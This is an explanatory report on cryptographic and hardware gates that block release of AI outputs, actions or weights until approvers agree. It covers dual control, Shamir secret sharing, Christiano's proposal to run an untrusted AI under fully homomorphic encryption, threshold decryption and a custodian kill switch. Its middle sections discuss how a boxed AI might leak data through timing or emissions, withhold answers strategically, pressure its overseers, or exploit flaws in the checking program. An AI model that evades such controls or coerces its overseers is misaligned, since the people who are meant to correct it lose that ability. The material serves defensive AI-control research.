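# Technically enforced authorization for releasing AI model outputs

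## What a technically enforced approval is, and the tools it is built from

Technically enforced authorization prevents a computer system from releasing something until a fixed number of named parties have approved. When it is applied to artificial intelligence, cryptography or hardware locks a model's answer, an action the model has requested, or the model itself until the approvals arrive. Most of the tools it uses are old. Public-key cryptography and secret sharing date from the 1970s, banks have kept keys in tamper-resistant boxes for decades, and work on code locks for American nuclear weapons was under way by the early 1960s.

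A rule that a company's cheques need two signatures is weaker than technical enforcement, because it holds only as long as whoever processes the cheque looks for the second signature. Anderson recounts in *Banking and Bookkeeping* (2020), a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, that banks in California suddenly stopped honouring such requests after they installed new processing equipment. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) describes a machine that signs a company's cheques digitally with a secret key that nobody holds and the machine does not store. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one piece of the key. With any three cards, the machine can compute the key, sign the cheque and destroy its copy of the key. Two cards are not enough to compute the key, so no change of equipment or habit at the company can produce a signature from them.

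An article on nuclear command in the defence magazine War on the Rocks distinguishes authority, which is legal or political, from ability, which is physical. It also distinguishes authentication codes, which prove that the person giving an order has the right to give it, from enabling codes, which unlock the missile or warhead. In this report, authorization means a recorded approval that works like an enabling code, in that a mechanism checks for it and the release does not happen without it. An approver is a person, institution or program whose approval counts, and the release gate is the component that checks approvals and allows or blocks the release.

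Many systems appear to enforce approvals but do not. Anderson warns that the separation of duties in accounting software may be only a "skin in the user interface", with the underlying data open to any technician who has a database editor. A gate is therefore best judged by what an administrator would have to break to bypass it.

### Outputs, actions and capabilities

A gate can hold back outputs, actions or capabilities. An output is information, such as a paragraph, a program or the design of a molecule. It is easy to copy and nobody can recall it once someone has read it, so a gate has to stop it before then. An action is a change in the world outside the model, such as a payment or a command to a laboratory robot. Another system normally has to carry it out, so a gate can sit at that system as well as next to the model. A capability is the lasting ability to produce outputs and actions.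 It consists of the model's weights (the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model) or the right to run them.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains why the last of these has two parts. A file of weights is information that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and it is also a tool when run on the right computer. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information, and can later revoke that access, which it can't do once someone has copied the file. Shevlane therefore separates use controls, which govern who may do what with a system, from controls on modification and reproduction, which stop the user from building a version without the use controls. Output gates are useless once the weights leave the developer's control, because the recipient can run the model without them.

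Withholding part of the information needed to use a model is a poor substitute for technical enforcement. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users couldn't use the model unless they found replacement code online, which gave them full use of it. Shevlane concludes that there is no "sweet spot" where a user knows enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones.

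### The parties a design has to trust

Every design involves four parties: the model, the operator, the approvers and outsiders. The operator is whoever manages the machines that run the model, and so has physical or administrative access to them. Outsiders are everyone else, including thieves and customers who want the output early. Designs differ mainly in which of the four they assume to be honest.

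The same hardware can protect a company from individuals or protect customers from the company. Smith (2010), in *Hardware Security Modules*, a handbook chapter on the devices in which banks keep their keys, lists the people a company may want protection from: cleaners who steal small electronics, employees acting from greed, anger or blackmail, and staff who are merely careless. This use assumes that the company is honest but some individuals are not. Such a device can also house the entire server side of a web shop to protect customers from the shop. In AI, this second use corresponds to the case where approvers do not trust a developer or data centre with its own machines.

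We must also assume that the approvers judge honestly and that nobody else holds their keys. Some trust always remains. Anderson estimates that a real bank has to trust thirty or forty people, among them the chief executive and the top system administrators. Banks and armies had no equivalent of the model. Unlike a warhead, a model may influence the approvers' decision by writing the text they base it on.

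### Signatures and encryption

A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute and that anyone can check. The signer generates two related keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. In RSA, a standard scheme, the signer first reduces the message to a short fingerprint *x*, called a hash, then raises *x* to a secret power *d* and keeps the remainder after division by a public number *N*. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to a second, public power, taking the remainder again, and seeing whether the result is *x*. Real systems also add padding to *x* before signing. The security depends on the size of *N*, and Smith gives 2,048 bits, which is over six hundred decimal digits, as the minimum acceptable length.

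Changing one character of the message changes the fingerprint, so an approver who signs a particular answer has approved only that answer. A signature shows only that someone used the key, which may have been stolen. It also stays valid after use, so an old approval could open the gate again unless each approval has a serial number and the gate keeps a record of the numbers it has already accepted.

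Public-key encryption uses a key pair the other way round. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. If a gate only checks signatures, an operator can get the release by replacing the gate's program or circuit with one that checks nothing. If the output is encrypted, removing the gate doesn't help the operator, because the output is still unreadable without the key. Encryption therefore suits outputs and weights, whose value lies in their content. It does less for actions. A command to open a valve is not secret, so protection depends on whether the valve's controller requires a signature.

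In ordinary computing, an answer exists in readable form on the machine that computes it before it can be encrypted. Fully homomorphic encryption solves this problem by allowing computation on data without decrypting it, but special hardware is the more common solution.

### Hardware that keeps secrets from its owner

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that holds keys and uses them only under set rules. It is often a small computer installed inside a larger one, the host. The host sends a request, and the module applies the key and returns the result without releasing the key. Smith notes that designers often choose an older, slower processor and little memory because of cost and heat. An HSM can therefore hold the key that guards a large AI model, but it has far too little processing power and memory to run the model.

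Specialists who design and attack these devices told Smith that none is tamper-proof, although sellers like to use the term, and that the best available protection combines four defences. Tamper resistance makes the package hard to open. The IBM 4758, for example, had an epoxy-like casing that broke drill bits during testing. Tamper evidence leaves visible traces, which help only if someone trustworthy inspects the device. Tamper detection uses sensors, such as the conductive mesh embedded in the 4758's casing. Tamper response erases the keys before the intruder reaches them, which also makes the module useless to its rightful owner.

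Attackers can avoid the casing in two ways. One is to use a side channel, which is information that leaks through by-products of computing such as timing or power use. An attacker who records the power consumption can sometimes work out the key. The other is to exploit flaws in the host computer's software. Smith thinks there is a good case that these flaws are a more serious threat than physical attacks such as drilling into the circuit board, because attackers can exploit them over the internet.

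An enclave, or trusted execution environment, applies the same idea to part of a full-sized processor. The chip sets aside an area whose contents the operator is meant to be unable to read or change, even with full control of the operating system, and typically encrypts that area's memory. Enclaves can run much larger programs than an HSM can. Because the operator may be dishonest, a distant approver uses attestation to check which program is running. When the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of the code and signs a statement containing that hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The approver checks the signature, compares the hash with that of a program the approver has already examined, and only then sends the enclave a decryption key. Attestation doesn't show whether the code is any good, and the approver still has to trust the manufacturer.

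### Quorums, and how to split a secret

A *k*-of-*n* quorum is a rule that at least *k* of *n* named approvers must agree. The obvious way to enforce it is to count signatures. Firms that hold cryptocurrency for clients already do this, according to *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026). A rule engine, usually inside an HSM, checks each approver's signature on a proposed transaction and signs the transaction with a master key once it has enough valid signatures. Porechna notes that an attacker who takes over the engine also gets the master key and no longer needs any approvals.

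The alternative is to ensure that the key does not exist in one place until *k* approvers act. Physical locks do this badly. Shamir starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. For every group of five, there must be a lock that none of the five can open but any other colleague can. This requires 462 locks, one for each group, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

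Shamir's own solution needs one number per person. Suppose that the secret is 7 and that any two of three approvers should be able to recover it. All arithmetic is modulo 11, meaning that only the remainder after division by 11 counts. The dealer picks a random slope, here 3, and draws the line

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* (mod 11)

whose value at *x* = 0 is the secret. The key shares are the values at 1, 2 and 3:

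- *f*(1) = 10
- *f*(2) = 13, which is 2 modulo 11
- *f*(3) = 16, which is 5 modulo 11

Two points determine a line. The line changes by the same amount at each step, so its value at 0 is *f*(1) minus the difference between *f*(2) and *f*(1), or 2*f*(1) − *f*(2). The first two approvers compute 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. The second and third compute 3*f*(2) − 2*f*(3) = 6 − 10 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11. The first and third can also get 7 with a slightly longer formula.

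Suppose a thief steals the first share, which is 10. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 10, 1 with a slope of 9, or 7 with a slope of 3. Each of the eleven possible secrets goes with exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all eleven remain equally likely. The thief has learned nothing about the secret, and a faster computer would not help. Most cryptography, including RSA, guarantees only that breaking it would take too long.

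Larger quorums need a curve instead of a line. Requiring any three approvers takes a parabola, and in general *k* approvers need a polynomial of degree *k* − 1, with a prime modulus larger than both the secret and the number of shares. Shamir recommends *n* = 2*k* − 1 for robustness. With three-of-five, the owners can lose two shares and still recover the key, while a thief with two shares learns nothing about it. Any three of the five can also block a release by refusing. Approvers can replace all their shares without changing the secret by drawing a new curve through the same starting point. Old shares then do not combine with new ones. A senior person can also hold more than one share. If the president of the company has three, the vice-presidents two and the other executives one, a threshold of three lets the president sign alone.

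The cheque-signing machine holds the complete key for a moment during each signature, so someone who had tampered with it beforehand could keep a copy. Secure multi-party computation, a family of protocols that let several parties compute a result together without seeing each other's data, can produce the signature without ever assembling the complete key.

Porechna proposes combining counting with splitting. Each approver signs as usual and also contributes a value computed from single-use key shares, and the gate opens only if both checks succeed. Someone who has stolen enough signing keys but no shares passes the first check but fails the second, unless the victims have already released their values for that slot. The evidence so far consists of proofs and a small demonstration program. Like the older systems, the scheme is intended for rare, high-value operations.

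### Nuclear weapons and bank keys

After the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, reported on how the United States controlled the nuclear weapons it kept in allied countries. *Nuclear Command and Control* (Anderson, 2020) quotes his account of an aircraft ready on a German or Turkish runway, with live weapons aboard and a foreign pilot in the cockpit, where the only American control was an eighteen-year-old sentry with a carbine. Kennedy ordered that the roughly 7,000 weapons dispersed to NATO commands come under American control by technical means. The result was the permissive action link, a lock built into the weapon that prevents it from arming without a code. Trying to bypass the lock triggers mechanisms that ruin the weapon, for instance by deforming its plutonium core. American doctrine came to require three separate conditions for a detonation: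 authorization from the president or a lawful successor, an environment that matches real use (a missile warhead must sense zero gravity, for example), and an unambiguous command from the officer on the spot.

The two-person rule applies to the people around a nuclear weapon. President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* describes how, in missile silos, two keys must be turned within a short interval and are too far apart for one person to reach both. The US Air Force's *AFI91-116* (2024) requires at least two authorized persons at any operation involving a nuclear weapon, with specific exceptions, and both must be able to detect an incorrect procedure. An older instruction, the US Air Force's *AFI 91-104*, treats a lone individual's mere opportunity to tamper in a restricted zone as a reportable violation. Approvers who cannot tell a dangerous AI output from a harmless one would not meet the standard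 in *AFI91-116*, however many of them signed.

These controls have failed too, mostly through people. Five inspectors who each miss a fault one time in ten should all miss it only one time in 100,000, but only if their mistakes are independent. In 2007 an aircraft flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six live nuclear warheads that nobody knew were aboard. Five successive checks should have caught them, but at each one the staff skipped the work or relied on somebody else's. Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, says that Strategic Air Command kept the authorization codes for its Minuteman missiles at 00000000 until 1977, which would have left the locks working as designed but effectively open. Others hold that this was a different, lesser code.

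Banks came to use similar methods for money. Under dual control, two or more people act together to authorize a transaction. Anderson's standard example is the letter of guarantee, in which one bank promises to cover a loan made by another. If a guarantee is forged, the bank that issued it learns of the fraud only when the borrower defaults. Anderson argues that when detection comes late and recovery is difficult, it is worth spending more on prevention. A cashier's till is the opposite case, so the bank just counts the money every evening. By that reasoning, an AI output that nobody can recall after release also justifies more spending on prevention.

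Cryptographic keys are subject to the same kind of control as guarantees. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security standards for payment cards, states in its *dual control* entry that no single person may have access to a key and that people who handle keys manually must split knowledge of them. For cash machines, two custodians each hold a number, and the two numbers add up to the key. When a supplier ships an HSM with keys already loaded, the Council's *PCI SSC Modifications to PCI PIN Security Requirements* (2014) require the device to stay inoperative until it is activated under dual control.

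Three circumstances made all this workable. First, releases were rare enough for two people to consider each one carefully. Nuclear launch codes may go unused for the life of the weapon, and a bank issues far fewer guarantees than it handles withdrawals. Anderson observes that staff will spend only so much effort on security rituals before they cut corners, and that running computer systems under split responsibility, where approvals would come up all day, is "just too tedious". Second, the approvers knew what they were agreeing to, because a warhead is either armed or not, and a guarantee names a sum and a borrower. Third, there was only one device to guard, a lock inside a bomb or a module inside a bank's computer, so designers could give it a great deal of attention. After tests showed that chip fragments a millimetre across survived the self-destruction of one nuclear control device,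 its programmers rewrote the software to store each key in two parts more than a millimetre apart.

AI systems fit this pattern better in some cases than in others. Transferring a model's weights to a new data centre is rare and easy to define, but every machine that runs the model then needs guarding. Commands to laboratory equipment can come close to the nuclear case if the equipment is specialized and few commands are permitted. Ordinary text fits worst, because a widely used model produces far more answers than any committee could read, and an approver can sign the exact bytes of an answer without knowing what a reader will be able to do with it.

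## Running an AI encrypted and decrypting only a checked answer

No committee can read everything a model writes, but a program might be able to check each answer before anyone can read it and keep the answers that fail unreadable. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), a post by Paul Christiano on the forum LessWrong, proposes running the AI under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), checking its answer while it is still encrypted, and decrypting it only if it passes. Christiano, who described himself at the time as a cryptographer and not an AI researcher, was thinking of a superintelligent program that might do damage through any contact with the world, including the heat and radio waves its computer gives off.

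### Computing on data without decrypting it

A toy scheme with whole numbers shows how a machine can compute on data that it cannot decrypt. The secret key is an odd number, here 101. To encrypt a bit (a 0 or a 1), the key-holder adds a small random even number and a large random multiple of 101. To decrypt, the key-holder divides by 101 and looks at the remainder. An odd remainder means 1 and an even remainder means 0. Here are two encryptions of 1:

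- 7 × 101 + 6 + 1 = 714
- 4 × 101 + 4 + 1 = 409

Anyone can add or multiply these two numbers without knowing the key. The sum is 1,123, which leaves a remainder of 12. Twelve is even, so the sum decrypts to 0, which is 1 + 1 modulo 2. The product is 292,026, which leaves a remainder of 35. Thirty-five is odd, so the product decrypts to 1, which is 1 × 1. Any program can be built from additions and multiplications of bits, so in principle a machine can run any of them this way.

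The small remainders, which cryptographers call noise, grow with each operation and can eventually make decryption fail. The two ciphertexts (encrypted values) above have noise of 7 and 5. Adding ciphertexts adds their noise, and multiplying them multiplies it. If someone multiplies the product by 409 again, the noise becomes 35 × 5 = 175. Because 175 is more than 101, division by 101 leaves a remainder of 74. That is an even number, so decryption gives 0 when the correct answer is 1.

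Real schemes use far longer numbers. Most now rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Many are also public-key schemes.

Noise limited how much anyone could compute on encrypted data until Craig Gentry introduced the first plausible fully homomorphic scheme in 2009, according to IBM Research's *Fully Homomorphic Encryption*. Gentry's solution, bootstrapping, works because decryption is itself a program that takes a ciphertext and the private key as inputs. The machine receives the private key in encrypted form and runs the decryption program under encryption. This produces a new ciphertext of the same bit, with noise only from the decryption program. Neither the bit nor the key is ever readable on the machine. As long as the decryption program is short enough to leave room below the noise limit, the machine can refresh its values whenever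 necessary and keep computing indefinitely. Cryptographers generally assume, without proof, that handing out a key encrypted under itself is safe.

### Christiano's box, step by step

With these tools, the procedure is as follows:

1. The developer uses the public key to encrypt the AI's code and the data it will need.
2. An operator runs the encrypted AI for a fixed time on a machine kept away from the private key.
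3. The AI writes its answer to an output channel, which is also encrypted.
4. The operator deletes the AI and runs a checking program on the encrypted answer. The result is one encrypted bit, which stands for pass or fail.
5. The key-holder decrypts that bit. If the answer failed, nothing more happens.
6. If the answer passed, the key-holder decrypts it.

Christiano wrote that FHE can hide the program as well as the data, because a program is just data for an interpreter. The interpreter itself can be an ordinary unencrypted program. Christiano was replying to some readers of the post who thought that FHE could hide only the data.

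In his own example, the boxed AI writes the code of a second AI, along with whatever is needed to verify that it is "certifiably friendly", meaning that an automatic test can show that it would act in humanity's interest. The operator then runs this second AI encrypted too, and the key-holder decrypts only its output. The box works equally well for simpler requests, such as a problem with one verifiably correct answer.

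In this design, the checking program decides whether to approve each answer. People can approve the program in advance, but they can't judge an individual answer because nobody can read it until after the decision. By contrast, the rule for nuclear weapons requires that both people present be able to recognize an incorrect procedure.

### Why the encrypted run should have no effect

Secure encryption means that nobody without the private key can tell, with any feasible amount of computing, which of two messages of equal length a ciphertext contains. Suppose an encrypted AI could affect the world in some detectable way, for instance by making its processor emit a radio signal. An observer without the key could then take a ciphertext containing either the AI or a harmless program of the same length, run it, and listen for the signal to tell which it was. Secure encryption rules this out, so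 the run can have no detectable effect that depends on what the ciphertext contains.

A machine's heat and radio emissions depend on the numbers it processes. Here those numbers are ciphertexts, and the AI cannot control how they look. One reader suggested that the AI could use the public key to search for values whose ciphertexts form a pattern visible from outside. Christiano answered that encryption mixes in random numbers, and that the AI cannot predict its ciphertexts without knowing those random numbers.

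Another reader proposed that the AI could send Morse code by alternating long and short computations. Christiano replied that an encrypted program cannot pause, because the machine performs the same sequence of operations whatever the program is doing. At a fork in the program, the machine computes both branches, and it runs for the full time even if the AI stops early. Everything the machine holds is encrypted, so leaking it would reveal nothing, whereas hardware security modules and enclaves process readable data that side channels can reveal.

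An AI in the box can still refuse to answer, and it may have reason to if it expects its developers to try again with a similar AI and more computing power. Other readers worried that an AI could influence its captors without sending a message. For example, it could create human-like minds inside the box and torment them, knowing that its captors would guess what it was doing. Christiano thought that an AI able to pressure people's consciences without sending a message would be dangerous before anyone put it in a box, and that the box would not make this worse.

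### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if the underlying mathematical problem is hard to solve. *A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI*, a reply to Christiano posted in July 2026, points out that nobody can currently prove that such problems are hard. A proof would also settle whether P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science. The reply recommends dividing the computation among several parties instead, which can work without assuming that any such problem is hard.

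Christiano said he did not trust the schemes "all that much", but he thought there was a significant chance that they were completely secure and that little would be lost if they were not. An AI can't argue or trick its way past a problem that really is infeasible, but it might help people outside the box find out whether the problem is infeasible. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in remarks that Willison (2026) reposted, argues that this is a good time for AI to become skilled at breaking ciphers, because the world is just moving to public-key methods based on newer problems. If those problems withstand the attacks, people will have more reason to trust them. The lattice problems behind FHE belong to the same newer generation, so the outcome also affects how much people can trust the box.

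The argument also does not cover the machine that holds the private key. Computations with a key usually leak some information as radiation, and Christiano thought that a sufficiently powerful AI might recover the key from detailed sensor data. He suggested doing these computations on a quantum computer, which he thought could probably prevent the leak. For the "fantastically paranoid", he suggested destroying the key.

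Bugs are a more ordinary danger. One reader preferred a conventional sandbox that wipes its memory at the end, because it would be simpler and easier to check. Christiano replied that most flaws in practice occur in the software around the cryptography, and that this software would be very simple here. But a conventional sandbox has to block every route out of the machine, including routes nobody has thought of.

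### Can anyone certify the answer?

Christiano considered the checking program, not the encryption, to be the weak point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, doubted that a suitable checking program could exist. He thought it very unlikely that people could build a hostile superintelligence and prove that a mind it designed was friendly, yet be unable to build a friendly AI themselves. The proof methods he had in mind start from a fairly simple program written by people with good intentions and preserve those intentions as the program rewrites itself. Checking a finished AI supplied by an enemy would require much stronger methods.

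Christiano replied that Yudkowsky underestimated how much it helps to have a superintelligence write the proof. People would only need a formal language in which they could define friendliness and a superhuman mind could find a proof. He conceded that finding such a language might be as hard as the original problem.

Other readers explained the reasoning behind this reply, which is that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and a computer can do it mechanically. One imagined a system of equations in which every solution is the code of a friendly AI. Solving it might be far beyond human ability, but anyone could plug in a proposed solution and see whether it worked. The same reader added that writing the equations would be the difficult part.

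So the dispute is about the definition of friendliness. Christiano is right that once a reliable program has checked a proof, it doesn't matter whether the source was hostile. But a valid proof that an AI satisfies the wrong definition is worthless, and a hostile superintelligence would look for the cases that the definition fails to exclude. Another participant said that the problem was choosing the axioms, not proving the theorems. Yudkowsky's doubt therefore still applies to proofs of friendliness.

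It applies much less to narrow questions. Christiano's example was a request for a short computer program that explains some physical data, where the checking program reports only whether the AI found one. If the request is for a proof of a theorem, the theorem itself defines success. Christiano advised against using a checking program too powerful for people to verify, and thought that some simple enough to verify in 2010 would already be useful. Most requests to language models have no such test. Even a correct answer can carry more information than its reader expects if the AI had several correct answers to choose from.

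The checking program must not accept bad answers, even if it rejects some good ones as a result. A reader proposed running two different checkers, each with a 50% chance of having a flaw that the AI could exploit, so that the AI would defeat both only a quarter of the time. Someone else objected that nobody could know that the flaws were independent. The five inspections that missed the live warheads in 2007 failed because their flaws were not independent.

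### What the encryption costs

In 2010 Christiano hoped that an encrypted program would run "only a couple billion times slower" with the cryptography of the day and dedicated hardware. He would not have been surprised if researchers eventually reduced the slowdown to a factor of 100.

*The pragmatic side of cryptographically boxing AI*, an essay first posted in August 2024 and since revised under another title, argues that the cost makes the scheme infeasible. It puts the overhead of FHE at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times, and the time to multiply two encrypted 32-bit integers at about 9 seconds. It also estimates that the cost grows in proportion to

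λ⁴ × 2ᴸ

where λ is the security level, typically 128 bits, and *L* is the depth of the computation, meaning the number of operations that have to follow one another. Training a large model involves a very long sequence of operations, so exponential growth would put it out of reach of any computer. The essay adds that even an overhead of ten times would be too much for companies that compete on the cost of training.

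The formula describes computation without bootstrapping, although it is supposed to include it. In the toy scheme, multiplying two equally noisy ciphertexts roughly doubles the number of digits in the noise, so the key needs twice as many digits for each extra level of multiplication. This doubling can produce a factor of 2ᴸ. Most encrypted AI systems use CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic that scales numbers down after each multiplication. *TurboFHE* (2026), which describes software for running encrypted language models on several graphics processors (GPUs), explains that the number of further multiplications a CKKS ciphertext supports grows roughly in proportion to the number of prime factors it has left. Each multiplication uses up one or more of these factors, and bootstrapping restores them. A computation that is twice as long therefore needs about twice as many bootstraps, and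 computing time grows with the number of operations.

The measurements in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) agree. The paper describes a system that generates text entirely under encryption. It chooses each token (a word or part of a word) and feeds it back into the model without decrypting anything, as Christiano's box would require. The researchers ran GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with about 124 million parameters, on Nvidia's H100 GPUs. A straightforward version needed 11,751 bootstraps and 4,715 seconds per token, which their optimizations reduced to 1,072 bootstraps and 544 seconds. Bootstraps fell by a factor of 11 and time by a factor of almost 9, so the time roughly tracks the number of bootstraps. Under the exponential formula, a depth of only 100 would multiply the computation by 10³⁰, and the system would not have finished even one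 token.

The essay's estimate that encryption slows a model by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 has proved more accurate. Without encryption, a GPU generates a GPT-2 token in a few milliseconds, so 544 seconds is roughly 100,000 times slower. For Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, the same researchers project 0.44 hours of bootstrapping per token when the model takes only 32 tokens of text into account. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take about nine days, and each token would take longer with longer texts. The approximations can also change the answer, and the researchers report steps at which the encrypted model chose a different token from the unencrypted one.

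The figure of 9 seconds for a multiplication is out of date. *Let's Talk How TFHE Became Practical*, by Gardrat, Leroy and colleagues, reports times of about 33 to 363 milliseconds with the TFHE scheme, depending on the hardware, for integers twice as long. That is 25 to 270 times faster, but still tens of millions of times slower than an ordinary multiplication, which takes about a nanosecond. TFHE is good at exact operations such as comparisons, but *Accelerating TFHE* (Shokri and Tsoutsos, 2026) still describes multiplication as a significant bottleneck. CKKS, another scheme, saves time by packing a whole list of numbers into one ciphertext, as *TurboFHE* describes, so that a single operation adds or multiplies all of them.

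Christiano's box would need more computation than these experiments suggest. Systems for encrypted text generation normally protect a customer's prompt from the company that runs the model, so they leave the model's weights readable on the server. In the box, the weights must be encrypted too, because an operator who could read them could run the model without encryption and skip the check. The machine then has to multiply ciphertexts by other ciphertexts instead of by ordinary numbers. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) treats the two kinds of multiplication as separate operations, and multiplying two ciphertexts requires an additional conversion with a special key.

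Encrypted weights would also need far more memory. *Cachemir* (2026), another system for encrypted text generation, packs 32,768 numbers into each ciphertext and uses a modulus of 1,763 bits. At full size, such a ciphertext takes about 29 megabytes, roughly 440 times as much as the same numbers in the usual 16-bit format. If every ciphertext stayed at full size, the weights of Llama-3-8B would grow from 16 gigabytes to about 7 terabytes, while the GPU in the *Cachemir* experiments has 80 gigabytes of memory.

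Intel's *Encrypted Computing* describes Heracles, a chip for this kind of arithmetic that Intel developed under DPRIVE, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully-encrypted data without decrypting it* reports on a demonstration at a chip design conference. By Intel's own measurements, Heracles was 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core Xeon processor in seven operations that FHE uses. The chip supports CKKS and bootstrapping, and has 48 gigabytes of fast memory.

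Both chips in the comparison were doing FHE, and ordinary computing is still much faster than either. Intel (2023) put the overhead of FHE in software at a million times. Dividing that by the speed-ups leaves a slowdown of roughly 180 to 930 times. Even this is optimistic for AI, because companies run their models on GPUs, which handle unencrypted models much faster than a Xeon does. The speed-ups are also for individual operations, while running a whole model requires moving huge ciphertexts in and out of memory.

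Gentry told Communications of the ACM that FHE's performance has improved faster than Moore's Law, the trend by which chips doubled their number of transistors about every two years. For now, Christiano's box is possible for a small model that answers a rare and valuable question, if its users can wait for days. Training or running a leading model in the box is too expensive, because it would take thousands of times more computing than it does outside the box.

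### The key-holder can still decrypt everything

The design has a gap that faster chips would not fix. The private key that decrypts the pass-or-fail bit also decrypts rejected answers, the AI's code and all its intermediate work. The encryption prevents the operator, but not the key-holder, from skipping the check. One reader pointed out that the key-holder might open a failed answer out of curiosity. The last two steps of the procedure therefore rely on the key-holder to follow the rules, and are no stronger than a company's rule that cheques need two signatures.

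Christiano's remedy was to destroy the original key and keep a "gimped" one that decrypts only a legitimate output. One way to make such a key is to write a program that contains the original key, checks the answer, and decrypts it only if it passes. Obfuscation then scrambles the program so that people can run it but cannot extract the key. By 2010 cryptographers had proved that no single method can do this for every program. Christiano noted that the proof does not rule out obfuscating particular programs, and he thought that a quantum version of his restricted key was possible even if a conventional one probably was not.

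In a later comment he wrote that credible proposals had since appeared for indistinguishability obfuscation, a weaker form of obfuscation that makes two programs with identical behaviour impossible to tell apart. He thought it would suit the task better than FHE, but that its computing overhead would make it even less competitive. He said the cryptography in his post was fine, but he no longer endorsed the idea or found it interesting.

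Unless the key is restricted or split among several people, one person can decrypt everything in the box without anyone else finding out.

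## Splitting the key or the computation among several parties

With threshold decryption, no single party holds the private key to an encrypted AI. Each approver holds one share of the key and uses it to compute a partial decryption of the answer. Anyone who collects partial decryptions from *k* approvers can combine them to read the answer without assembling the key. Shamir's cheque-signing machine, by contrast, briefly held the complete key each time it signed.

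### Decrypting with shares of a key

*Tulva* (Cini, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026) bases threshold decryption on a decryption procedure that almost all FHE schemes share. The key-holder multiplies part of the ciphertext by the key, subtracts the result from the rest, and rounds.

In a small example modulo 11, the ciphertext is the pair (5, 8) and the private key is 7. The key-holder computes 7 × 5 = 35, which is 2 modulo 11, and subtracts the 2 from 8 to get 6. A result near 0 means the encrypted bit is 0, and a result near 5 means it is 1. Since 6 is near 5, the bit is 1, and the difference of 1 is the noise.

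Suppose that three approvers hold Shamir shares of the key. In the earlier example, the shares of 7 were 10, 2 and 5, any two of which were enough to recover it. The first approver computes 10 × 5 = 50, which is 6 modulo 11, and the second computes 2 × 5 = 10. The rule for recovering a secret from the first two shares is to double the first and subtract the second. Applied to these two results, it gives 2 × 6 − 10 = 2. This is the number that the key-holder subtracted from 8, and the approvers found it without computing the key.

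The example is too simple to be safe. Anyone who knows the ciphertext and sees the first approver's 6 can work out that approver's share, because 10 is the only number below 11 that gives 6 when multiplied by 5 modulo 11. Real schemes add a large random error to each partial decryption. *Arbitrary-Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Lower Complexity* (2025) notes that without this error, someone who knows both the message and the unrounded result can also calculate the noise in the ciphertext, which helps to reveal the key.

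Splitting the key adds very little time. With a quorum of 16 out of 512 approvers, Cini and colleagues measured 3.7 milliseconds for a partial decryption and 0.5 milliseconds to combine the results, after half a second of preparation that anyone can do. By comparison, generating one token with GPT-2 under encryption took 544 seconds.

The approvers in this scheme can act at different times and in any order. Some other schemes fix the list of participants in advance or need them all online together, which would be awkward for a committee drawn from several institutions. A partial decryption works much like a signed approval, since it applies to only one ciphertext. But an approver cannot withdraw it once it is public, so if 15 of the required 16 approvers have published theirs, any one more can complete the decryption.

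Many answers will get some approvals but not enough for release. Cini and colleagues prove that their scheme still protects a message when an attacker has seen fewer partial decryptions of it than the quorum requires. They know of no earlier security definition for threshold FHE that covers this case.

*Tulva* does not work directly with CKKS, the approximate scheme that most encrypted AI systems use, but threshold versions of CKKS exist. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), several sites fitted a survival model to lymphoma data, and every site had to supply a partial decryption before anyone could read a result. The coefficients matched those from unencrypted data to within 1.73 × 10⁻¹². Requiring every site to take part gives each one a veto, but one lost share makes every result unreadable. Wong (2025), in *The Landscape of Multi-Party Fully Homomorphic Encryption*,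 notes that lower thresholds are much more common because parties crash or go offline. Wong found only two open-source libraries, Lattigo and OpenFHE, with robust support for several parties as of spring 2025.

Companies such as Zama and Fhenix already sell something close to a release gate for blockchains. One group of computers runs contracts on encrypted account balances. A separate committee, whose members change over time, decrypts only particular results, such as the final price in an auction.

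In an AI release gate, each approver would also need to verify where a ciphertext came from before helping to decrypt it, for instance by repeating the encrypted check. The same key shares decrypt any ciphertext made with the matching public key, so an operator could otherwise present a rejected answer's ciphertext and claim that it was the pass-or-fail bit.

### Creating the shares

In *Tulva*, a trusted dealer generates the complete private key and hands out the shares. A dishonest dealer could keep a copy without the approvers ever knowing. Cini and colleagues say that secure multi-party computation (MPC) could in principle replace the dealer, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

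Other schemes already work without a dealer. In *Arbitrary-Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Lower Complexity*, each party chooses its own secret, splits it among all the parties, and adds up the shares it receives. The private key is the sum of all the secrets, but nobody ever calculates that sum. Every party has to take part in generating the key, even if a smaller quorum can decrypt later.

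### A kill switch held by custodians

*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a forum post, describes using a split key to control everything that enters or leaves an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. The developer trains and runs the AI under FHE. Each of *n* custodians holds a share of the key, and *m* of them must act before anyone can submit readable text to the AI or read its output. An obfuscated program combines the shares, so the key stays hidden even while it is in use. If the custodians notice bad behaviour, they destroy enough shares that fewer than *m* remain. The AI can still run, but it can no longer understand the world or affect it in any intelligible way.

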